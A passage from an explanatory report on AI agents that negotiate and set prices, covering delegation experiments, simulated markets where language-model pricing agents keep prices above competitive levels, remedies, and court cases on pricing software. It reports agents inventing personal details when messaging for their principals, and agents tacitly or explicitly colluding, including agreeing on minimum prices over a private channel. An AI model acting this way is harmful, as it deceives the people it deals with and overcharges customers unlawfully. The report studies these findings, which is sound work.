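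Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer agent and one for a seller agent, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting the instructions. Their bonus rose with the surplus their agents obtained, so everyone had the same goal, whatever their own taste in cars or attitude to risk. If the agents simply pursued this goal, results should have differed only because a language model's output varies slightly each time.

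When agents negotiated for people, the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly, and much of the variation depended on who had written the instructions. Participants' characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17 percent of the variation, although the agents had no information about these characteristics. Imas and colleagues also turned each set of instructions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the embeddings explained 63 percent of the variation. Embeddings are detailed enough that they can also fit some chance variation, but the result suggests that differences between people reached the agents through what they wrote.

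*Agentic Interactions* reports that some traits had the opposite effect when people bargained through agents from the one they had in person. The paper finds that people differ predictably in "machine fluency," the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's goal. For example, a buyer who hates confrontation might write a precise plan and get a better deal than a natural haggler who writes only "get me a good price." Delegation can therefore change who has bargaining power as well as how much the results vary.

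An agent can also lack knowledge that its principal has. In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had guessed his taste correctly but had not learned from the interview that he owned one. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologized for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic says such details were invented and suspects that the model was role-playing a person chatting online. In a sale with more at stake, a false claim made on a principal's behalf could cause a dispute.

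The user's involvement may also matter. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compares agents that negotiate alone with agents whose users are present. In its game about dividing $100, an agent working alone gets the payoffs in its prompt, while an agent with a user has to ask for preferences and guidance before it makes or accepts a proposal. A difference between the two could therefore come from what the agent knows, from the user's presence, or from both.

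Even a perfect copy of the principal could get a different price than she would, because the other side may treat it differently. If people offer a person 42 points and an AI agent 38, as in Osaka, the principal loses four points by sending the agent. Modelers who assume that all agents are equally skilled will probably predict too little variation in outcomes. If they instead assume that each agent is as skilled as its principal, they will get closer to the right amount of variation but may be wrong about who does better.

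### Why telling an agent to negotiate hard had little effect

Project Deal and *Agentic Interactions* seem to disagree about whether an agent's model or its instructions matter more. In Project Deal, the choice of model affected prices, but instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Imas and colleagues found that instructions mattered a great deal and that better models made "not much of a difference". Anthropic acknowledges this tension.

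One reason may be that telling an agent to be aggressive doesn't give it a strategy. An employee in Project Deal told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", whereas participants in the car experiment wrote what the researchers called a strategic playbook, saw examples of good and bad instructions, and could revise their own after testing them. For the bicycle, "negotiate hard" leaves almost every decision to the model, while "open at $110, never come down by more than $5 at a time, and stop at $80" leaves far fewer. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and judge only whether each person had asked for aggressive bargaining, so a vague request and a detailed plan could count the same.

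Aggression can also have effects that cancel out. Written strategies clearly mattered in the negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues. Aggressive agents there sometimes got good terms when they reached a deal but were more likely to reach deadlock, as Walsh explains in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. The results of aggression also depend on the other side's instructions. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) assigned personalities to models in a buying and selling game. "Competitive" or "cunning" sellers got high prices from "altruistic" or "cooperative" buyers, while soft sellers who met aggressive buyers got low ones. Averaging over many kinds of opponent could easily hide such effects.

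Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining difference was about $1 and not significant. The adjustment is right if these sellers owned better things, but if they asked for more because they were aggressive, it removes some of the effect that Anthropic wanted to measure.

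The test of instructions was also much weaker than the test of models. Anthropic assigned models at random and could compare the same person's results with each one. But people chose their own instructions and kept them in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare aggressive sellers only with different people selling different things. Aggressive instructions raised the chance of a sale by an estimated 5.2 percentage points, close to the 6.6 points for Opus, but the estimate was far less precise. The experiment may therefore have had too little data to detect an effect of instructions.

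Better models may have helped so little in the car experiment because its agents bargained only over the price of one car, which left a stronger model little to improve once it had good instructions. In Project Deal, an agent had to choose among more than 500 listed items, find someone to trade with and decide when to move on. The number of deals an agent completes depends on these skills, and it was Opus's most clearly established advantage there.

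## Simulated markets in which language models set prices

The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn to keep prices high. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first posted in 2024, that agents built on a language model can do it within 300 periods. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, summarizes the 2026 version and repeats its main experiment with a cheaper model.

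### Two sellers and two prompts

Fish and colleagues used the two-seller market from Calvano's simulations, with a cost of $1, a competitive price of about $1.47 and a monopoly price of about $1.92. In every period, each agent is given its cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices in the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote in the previous period. It is not told how demand depends on price, and it cannot send messages to the other seller. They chose GPT-4 after testing candidate models as monopolists, since little can be learned about competition from a model that cannot find a good price without a rival.

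The next experiment compared two prompts, both of which told the agent to maximize its long-run profit. The cautious prompt added that the agent should avoid anything that undermines profitability. The exploratory prompt encouraged it to try different strategies, including risky or aggressive pricing, and stated that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices generally ended above the competitive level, although neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation. Prices were much higher with the cautious prompt and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. Agents with the cautious prompt already understood that a lower price sells more, so the exploratory prompt seems to have shifted the agents' focus rather than given them new information.

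Fish and colleagues report that their main findings for GPT-4 also hold for newer models. The size of the effect varies. In Garra's runs with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76 percent of the markets with the cautious prompt ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the exploratory prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. A firm can therefore raise or lower market prices unintentionally through the way it words its agent's goal.

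### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues looked for the agents' motives in their notes and found more concern about price wars among agents given the cautious prompt. This alone does not show that the concern raised prices, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. So they rewound finished simulations, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and had it choose a price again. The agent chose a significantly higher price, while notes that favored undercutting led to lower prices.

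This is good evidence that fear of a price war affects an agent's price. Whether the other seller would really retaliate is a separate question, which Fish and colleagues examined by estimating how each agent's price depends on the previous period:

price = a + γ × (own last price) + δ × (rival's last price).

Here, a is a constant for each seller in each run. If γ is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, a rival's one-period cut of 10 cents lowers the agent's price by 2 cents in the next period and by 1 cent in the period after that. Both coefficients were positive, which is consistent with agents punishing price cuts and then gradually forgiving them, but an agent that merely imitates its rival would produce the same pattern. The forced price cuts that Calvano and colleagues used are a stronger test for punishment.

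### Two sellers that differ

Keppo and colleagues tested how differences between two sellers affect prices. Most of their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by writing a discount factor of 0.95 or 0 in its prompt, and in some runs they hid the rival's past prices from one seller. Each run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. The table shows how far the average price was from the competitive price.

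| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1 (10 runs) | GPT-5-mini (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, one cannot see the other's prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |

The DeepSeek pair with one seller that cared only about current profit still charged 10 percent more than the competitive price, even though in theory such a seller should end collusion by undercutting. But the higher prices may not be collusion. In a typical run, the patient seller charged $1.65 and the short-sighted one $1.60. If the short-sighted seller makes its most profitable reply each period, the market's demand formula implies that the patient seller earns the most by charging about $1.64. The short-sighted seller's best reply to that is about $1.55, which is also above the competitive price. A patient seller that has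 learned how its rival reacts can therefore raise both prices without threatening the rival.

In a typical run, the seller that could not see its rival's prices settled at $1.60 and did not respond when the other seller tried to lead the price up. The better-informed seller then tried undercutting and settled at $1.55. The demand formula implies that this five-cent difference gave it about 22 percent more sales and 12 percent more profit than its rival. Both sellers ran on the same model, so the advantage came from better information rather than greater capability.

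When the sellers differed, GPT-5-mini's prices fell from $2.31 to $2.00 or $2.09, which is still above the monopoly price. The drop corrected an overpricing mistake and brought the sellers close to their maximum joint profit. At $2.31, so many customers buy nothing that the sellers' profit is barely above the competitive level, with a profit-gain index of about 0.14. At $2.00, the index is about 0.96. Keppo and colleagues nonetheless conclude that such differences make collusion fragile, and that GPT-5-mini shows the same pattern.

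A difference in model size hardly affected the price. When a 32-billion-parameter agent competed with a 14-billion-parameter one, the price still settled 21 percent above the competitive level, although this took 458 periods instead of 195. The larger model kept its price steady while the smaller one experimented and gradually learned to follow. In a typical run, the larger model's price settled at $1.75, five cents below the smaller model's.

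Agents paired with a Q-learning program never settled on a common price. Keppo and colleagues say this kind of difference between sellers disrupts collusion entirely, because the program cannot interpret the agent's attempts to cooperate. But when the program kept learning during the game, the final price was 8 percent above the competitive level, slightly more than in the runs where one seller lacked data.

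### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient sellers. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level and conclude that collusion fails with five sellers. However, they measured all three prices against the competitive price in a market with two sellers. Adding sellers lowers the competitive price, so the table compares each market with its own benchmarks, calculated from the same demand formula.

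| Patient sellers | Observed price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% |
| Three | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| Four | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% |
| Five | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a stable price, but even the lowest price in the final period was on average well above the competitive price. Adding sellers made collusion weaker and slower to develop, and four sellers took 542 periods to settle. The published percentages understate how much customers overpay in a market with five sellers.

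### Four models from four companies

Real competitors may buy their agents from different vendors. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated markets with four sellers, using the cheapest current model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. All used little or no reasoning. The prompt was a shortened version of the cautious one, and each agent saw the last 20 periods. Lee tested 11 mixes of models, running each mix 20 times for 200 periods. The table shows averages for the last 50 periods, when the competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05.

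| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 | 1 |
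| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | $1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | $1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 |

Profits in the first four rows range from near-monopoly to below the competitive level, which shows that the agents differ. The result of a mixed market is also not simply the average of its members' results. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers colluded more successfully together than either model did with its own copies, while Claude and DeepSeek together did worse than the average of their separate markets.

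Opening prices help explain this. Gemini opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50 in every run. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, and then both models almost stopped changing them. A market with two Gemini sellers started higher and usually settled at a higher price. DeepSeek pulled prices down further in the early periods because it cut its price almost two thirds of the time when a rival newly undercut it.

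Some high prices hurt sellers as well as customers. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices froze at $3.00, where about 93 percent of customers buy nothing and each seller earns less than half its competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative outcome. GPT's prices drifted throughout the game, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling. Customers in an all-GPT market paid more than a monopolist would charge, but a regulator who looked only at profits would mistake the market for a competitive one.

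Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage competing firms to use different pricing software. Lee's results support this only in part. Customers kept 94 percent of the benefit of competition when all four models were present, but with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, customers were no better off than under a monopoly. Across all mixes of models, the average index was 0.31, compared with 0.40 for markets with a single model. This difference could easily be due to chance.

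The evidence for individual mixes is also limited. After correction for seven comparisons, only the market with one of each model differs significantly from its single-model baseline, and only on one of Lee's two tests. All four models are small, and larger ones might behave differently.

### The seller that keeps the price up

Colluding sellers may not share the gain fairly. If all four sellers in Lee's market charge the monopoly price, each earns a profit of 0.20 per period. If one cuts its price to $1.50, its profit rises to 0.34 and the others' profits fall to 0.08 each, about what they would earn under full competition. The seller that cuts its price takes customers from the other three, and it can charge $1.50 instead of $1.33 only because their prices are so high.

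In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. At those prices, each DeepSeek seller gets about 27 percent more customers than a Gemini seller. It makes 79 cents on each sale, compared with Gemini's 85, so its profit is about 18 percent higher. Both kinds of seller overcharge customers, while DeepSeek also takes profit from Gemini.

Gemini could have threatened to match the lower price, but it rarely did. After period 30, it cut its own price in response to only 22 percent of new undercuts, and Claude did so in response to 18 percent. These markets therefore do not fit the theory that fear of punishment keeps prices high. Prices stayed high because most sellers had stopped experimenting, which resembles the poor-learning explanation for collusion among simpler programs. A more capable seller could probably undercut the others further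 without retaliation.

Gemini's index was 0.72 against its own copies and 0.59 when it shared the market with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's index was only 0.24 in a market of four DeepSeek sellers, because none of them kept the price up for the others to undercut, but it rose to 0.87 when two of its rivals ran on Gemini. DeepSeek seems to exploit Gemini, though its low index against its own copies means it is not clearly the more capable seller. Each firm would therefore prefer its competitors to use Gemini. Lee did not test markets with three sellers of one model and one of another, so the results don't show whether a Gemini seller would gain by switching to DeepSeek.

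In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with one of each, but Claude's index in that market was higher than DeepSeek's (0.16 versus 0.12). Lee notes that a regulator looking for the firm that led the price up would find one that gained relatively little from it.

### What an agent sees

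Two firms that use the same model can still give it different information. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, mainly with Gemini 3 Flash. In their main market, products are identical, the cheapest seller gets every customer, and sellers tied for the lowest price share the customers. Each unit costs 10 cents, and customers will pay up to 36 cents.

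One kind of agent set a price every period after seeing the full recent history, including its rival's prices. When two such agents competed, customers kept 15 percent of the surplus. Another kind saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 periods, it chose a probability for each possible price, and the software drew prices at random according to those probabilities. When two of these agents competed, customers kept 95 percent of the surplus.

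Bichler and colleagues returned to the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used and changed one feature at a time to find out which difference mattered. Having the models choose probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history each roughly halved the rise above the competitive price, and doing both reduced it further. With all the changes combined, the price rose only 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely between them, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

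Hiding prices does not always help customers. In one run, an agent with the full history competed against one that received only summaries and its rival's price. Both agents' prices settled near the 36-cent ceiling. In the last 100 periods, the agent with summaries matched its rival's price two thirds of the time and charged about a penny less the rest of the time. It made half the sales when prices matched and all of them when it charged less, which gave it 66 percent of the profit. In another run, Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's price from the agent with summaries. The average price fell to 26 cents, still far above cost, and that agent's share of the profit rose to 71 percent. Its own sales still showed that high prices worked.

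Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest." One agent keeps restoring a high price, and another profits by charging slightly less. Which agent harvests can change between runs. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and no reasoning, two agents shared the profit equally at the ceiling. With medium reasoning, one of them took 96 percent of the profit while the price stayed at 34 cents. These are single runs, so they don't show how often either outcome occurs.

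A language model can also learn to steer a simpler program. One program in the study raised its price by a step after every sale and lowered it by a step after every period without one. The language model began matching its price exactly in period 3. Each tie gave the program some sales, so it raised its price and the model followed. Both reached the price ceiling in period 21 and stayed there. The same kind of agent did badly against a more capable program, which could calculate what every possible price would have earned. That program priced one or two steps below the agent and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the agent stopped holding its price up, and both prices fell to about 19 cents.

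Firms may want language-model agents even when those agents do not raise prices. The agents that worked from summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of the profit against four common learning programs, mostly by charging less while the programs were still experimenting. Over the test's 2,000 periods, customers kept most of the surplus, but the learning programs' owners lost business.

### Agents that can send messages

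Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a pricing game that it described in August 2026, in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximize their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent had warned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market.

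This is explicit collusion, and the agents arrived at it from a goal that concerned only their own profit. When Anthropic also removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because competing sellers with identical products and costs should also end up with identical prices. Anthropic's account does not give the prices needed to distinguish collusion from competition.

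### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude, but experiments have produced mixed results. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, their average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. At that price, each seller earns about a tenth of its competitive profit, so a firm would have little reason to use such a prompt. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that a regulator could check whether a firm had used one.

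The low price does not show that the warning restored normal competition, because GPT-5-mini seems to price badly in some situations and the warning may have created one of them. Even without the warning, the model charged about $1.05 when prompted to care only about current profit. Against a rival charging that price, it could have more than tripled its profit by charging about $1.33.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban with rules that carry penalties. Their sellers choose how much of several goods to produce and can collude by dividing the market. For example, if two shops both sell bicycles and scooters, one might drop bicycles and the other scooters, so that each has a monopoly on the product it keeps. The researchers tested three pairs of identical models and three pairs of models from different companies, with 90 runs under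 each set of rules.

The rules with penalties are public. They list the statuses a seller can have, the evidence that changes a seller's status, the sanctions that follow and how a seller can regain good standing. One program checks market results for signs of collusion, and another applies the sanctions and records them in a log that nobody can alter. Neither program directly changes an agent's decisions. With these rules, severe collusion fell from 45 runs (50 percent) to 5 (5.6 percent), and the average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the study's scale. The written ban alone did not reliably reduce collusion.

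The three studies used different models, wording and types of market, and any of these may explain their different results for bans. The effect of penalties is easier to predict because they change what is profitable. Suppose each bicycle shop charges 90 dollars instead of the competitive 40 and sells five bicycles a week, a weekly overcharge of 250 dollars. If a shop has a 40 percent chance of having to pay three times the overcharge, its expected damages are 300 dollars, more than it gained. Lowering the collusive price doesn't help, because the expected damages are still a fifth more than the gain. With the same 40 percent chance, a fixed fine of 500 dollars would cost 200 dollars on average at any price, so a shop that colluded would choose the highest price it could.

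Garra tested such damages, based on a 2005 model by Harrington, by subtracting their expected amount from the agents' profits. Prices with the cautious prompt fell close to the competitive level, and the two prompts no longer produced significantly different results. But DeepSeek-V3.1 had not raised prices much before damages were added, so the damages had less to correct than they would with GPT-4. The experimenter also knew the exact competitive price, which a real authority would have to estimate to calculate an overcharge.

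Garra's most effective remedy was another seller that entered the market at random. With either prompt, prices fell below the level that theory predicts for a market with such an entrant. Customers benefit from these lower prices, but the sellers may raise them again once they learn that charging more is in their own interest.

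## Evidence from deployed systems and court cases

Researchers who study real markets usually have to infer which software each seller uses and what the competitive price would be, whereas an experimenter running a simulated market knows both. The main field studies concern pricing software at petrol stations and apartment buildings, not agents built on language models.

### Petrol stations in Germany

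Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examined how it affected stations' margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price. The researchers had detailed price data because German stations must report every price change in real time. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the work in a shorter article with the same title. According to the vendors, the software is a learning algorithm that trains on past prices, sales and costs, and most stations let it run without human intervention.

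The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. They tracked four measures for each station: how many times a day it changed prices, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these measures came within the same four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

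Adopting the software raised margins by about 15 percent on average, but only stations with a local rival gained. If the software only helped stations forecast demand or follow wholesale costs, stations without rivals should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40 percent. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) estimate that pump prices rose by 4 euro cents per litre when both stations in a two-station market adopted it.

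In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the programs were learning not to compete. Another possible reason is that station managers took a year to trust the software and stop overriding it. If the petrol software learned to collude, it learned much faster than the Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, perhaps because it had trained on old data first.

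Stations in markets where everyone had adopted also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues found. It also fits simple price matching, which can keep prices high without any learned strategy, because a station gains almost nothing from a cut that its rival matches within minutes.

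The study's main weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behavior. A station that changed its prices more often because it had a new manager could look like an adopter. The draft used three signs of adoption instead of four, classified 30 percent of stations as adopters and found that margins rose by only 9 percent on average. The average effect therefore depends on how the researchers define adoption. The estimate for markets where every station adopted is more stable, since it was already 38 percent in the draft.

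Stations that buy such software may also have higher margins for other reasons, such as better management. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that some headquarters had helped pay for the software. This method fails if headquarters changed something else about pricing at the same time. In the draft, a second method based on local broadband quality gave similar but somewhat larger effects.

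Even if the effect is real, its cause is unclear because the researchers could not see which vendor's software each station used. Two programs from different vendors may have learned to avoid price wars, or the stations may have shared a vendor whose software used data from both. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities survey the stations to find out, because the two cases need different remedies.

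### RealPage and pooled data

Researchers and courts know much more about the software used in the American apartment market. RealPage, a Texas company, sells competing landlords a shared system that recommends rents. The U.S. government sued RealPage in August 2024. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025) calls the suit one of the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software.

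According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products, YieldStar and AIRM, collected rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from landlords, and used this private data to recommend rents to those landlords' competitors. Rules called "guardrails" could override the model, and the department says they tended to push rents up. Landlords do not have to follow the recommendations (Fortune, 2025).

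Pooled private data increases sellers' power by showing them when buyers have lost an alternative. Suppose a renter would pay up to $2,100 a month for an apartment, and the building across the street advertises a similar one for $1,900. A landlord who sees only the advertisement has to come down to about $1,900. But if the pooled data shows that the other building leased its last empty apartment this morning, the landlord can hold out for $2,100, knowing before the renter does that she has lost her outside option. This information helps even a landlord who cares only about this month's rent, whereas tacit collusion usually requires patient sellers who expect retaliation if they cut their prices.

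The same data can help renters, because a landlord who learns that nearby buildings are half empty has a reason to lower the rent sooner. The risk of collusion is greater when one program recommends rents for two competing buildings. The program can choose the rents that earn the most in total, so the landlords don't have to find a collusive price by trial and error or threaten each other. A vendor that sees every lease can also spot a secret discount that a rival landlord would miss, which makes such discounts less tempting.

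The department and RealPage proposed a settlement on November 24, 2025, and a judge approved it in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). It has these main terms:

- RealPage can no longer use competing landlords' private data when it calculates a rent. There are narrow exceptions. For example, a building with less than two years of records may borrow data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area if its own landlord has nothing comparable.
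- RealPage can train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease.
- The existing models cannot distinguish between areas smaller than a state. Future models trained on sensitive private data cannot distinguish between areas within the country at all.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on how far rents can fall must apply equally to how far they can rise.
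- A monitor will oversee RealPage for three years.

RealPage pays no financial penalty under the settlement, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), and WSOC-TV reports that the company does not have to admit wrongdoing. The terms remove the landlord's advantage in the example, because the software would no longer have data on this morning's lease. Competing landlords can still use the same models, so their rents may still move together to some extent.

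Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords and property managers. The renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced settlements of $359.9 million covering leases between October 2018 and November 2025. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court has since approved the settlements in an October filing. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and no trial established whether they fixed rents.

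Separately, nine states settled with two landlords, Greystar and LivCor, for $7 million each. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $7 Million Settlement with Property Management Company* (2026) says that in June the states were still pursuing RealPage and three other landlords.

### How much the software raised rents

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to identify which management companies had adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019. They then compared rents and occupancy in buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area.

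Apart from any collusion, the software seems to have helped landlords react faster to the market. The study found that during the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents than others and filled more of their apartments, which benefited renters. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies.

Other evidence points to coordination. In neighborhoods where more buildings used the same software, those buildings charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. If the software only made buildings react faster, its spread should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. But rising costs could also produce higher rents and lower occupancy, so Calder-Wang and Kim added a more formal test.

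The researchers test whether the rents are better explained by each landlord maximizing his own profit or by all users of the same software maximizing their joint profit. After estimating how readily renters switch between buildings, they can calculate the costs that a landlord must have had under each explanation. An explanation is probably wrong if it implies that a building's costs jump for reasons that should not affect them. Joint profit maximization explained the rents better among users of the same software, but the researchers did not find coordination between users of two rival programs. RealPage, which owned one of the programs, bought the other in 2017, and the result for the combined group of users was not statistically significant.

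Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised rents by an average of $25 a month per apartment in 2019. Across the 4.2 million affected apartments, that is about $1.26 billion a year, though they put it at about $1.5 billion. If the monthly figure held for all seven years that the renters' settlements cover, the total would be nearly $9 billion, and the settlements would return about 4 percent of it. Penalties that small would do little to deter collusion. However, Calder-Wang and Kim stress that they tested only whether rents were consistent with joint profit maximization, not whether anyone broke the law.

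The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination, and its estimate was much larger. It put the average overcharge at $70 a month per apartment and the total at more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. That works out to about 4.5 million apartments, so the two estimates differ mainly in the overcharge per apartment.

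In a PYMNTS article, the economists Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol suggest why the effect might be small. If one building raises its rent and the building next door is 97 percent full, few of the departing tenants can move there. The second building gains little from the first one's increase, so the landlords have little to gain from setting rents together.

It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from coordination. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, that shared information can change prices even when every landlord sets rents independently. If a landlord holds out for $2,100 because the software's data show that the competing building is full, the renter pays more even though the landlords have not coordinated. A ban on pooling data would remove both effects, but a court deciding whether landlords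 colluded needs to tell them apart.

### Parallel prices and agreements

American antitrust law allows a company to copy a competitor's price but not to agree on a price with the competitor. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law on such cases, applies only to agreements. In a podcast by the law firm Goodwin, the lawyer Arman Oruc gives the example of a petrol station owner who sees a competitor charging $5.50 a gallon. The owner may charge $5.50 too, but he breaks the law if he calls the competitor to ask whether she will stick to that price.

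Competitors who use the same software may never contact each other. Plaintiffs therefore often allege a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub and its customers are the spokes. They also have to show a "rim", an agreement among the customers themselves. Two appeals courts have considered this kind of claim against casino hotels that used pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn. The table draws on Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas*, which describes both cases.

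| | *Gibson v. Cendyn* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| **Argument on appeal** | The hotels' separate licenses with one vendor together restrain competition | The hotels agreed among themselves, through the vendor, to fix room rates |
| **Alleged use of rivals' private data** | None | Current prices and occupancy |
| **Alleged freedom to reject recommendations** | No obligation to accept them | Overrides only in extreme circumstances, and hotels accepted about 90% |
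| **Result** | Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, August 2025 | Third Circuit reversed the dismissal, July 2026 |

*Cornish-Adebiyi* was the first federal appeals decision to let such a claim go forward. The lower court had dismissed it partly because the hotels adopted the software at different times over 14 years, but the Third Circuit did not consider this enough to defeat the claim. It also ruled that the plaintiffs, who did not yet have access to the defendants' evidence, did not have to explain how the software used the private data, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos*. The decision does not establish that the hotels colluded, or even that the software works as the plaintiffs claim.

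Lawyers disagree about whether the two appeals courts follow different rules. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, say the ruling arguably creates a split between them, and note that the Supreme Court declined to review *Gibson* earlier in 2026. *Leaving Las Vegas* calls the decisions largely compatible because the plaintiffs made different allegations. Lower-court rulings fit the second reading. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*, these courts have generally let a case proceed if the plaintiffs alleged that the vendor pooled competitors' private data, and dismissed it if they did not.

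A high acceptance rate for price recommendations is weak evidence of an agreement, since a hotel acting alone would also follow good ones most of the time. The Atlantic City plaintiffs' claim that room rates rose while occupancy fell is stronger, because a hotel with more empty rooms normally has a reason to charge less. But rising costs could also produce this pattern, as in the study of rents by Calder-Wang and Kim.

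If plaintiffs prove an agreement, the court must still decide how to judge it. Some agreements, such as ordinary price-fixing, are illegal "per se", so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. For others, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the harm to competition against any benefits. According to an analysis by the law firm Paul Weiss, summarized by PYMNTS, courts differ on which standard applies to pricing software, and they may treat a vendor that trains a model on competitors' data more leniently than one that uses the data to recommend today's price.

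Some states have passed their own laws on pricing algorithms. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and from coercing anyone to adopt its recommended price. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. Under a New York law on residential rents that took effect in December 2025, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows recommendations from software that coordinates information from several landlords is treated as having entered an illegal agreement, so plaintiffs don't have to prove a separate agreement among the landlords.

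### Whether existing law is enough

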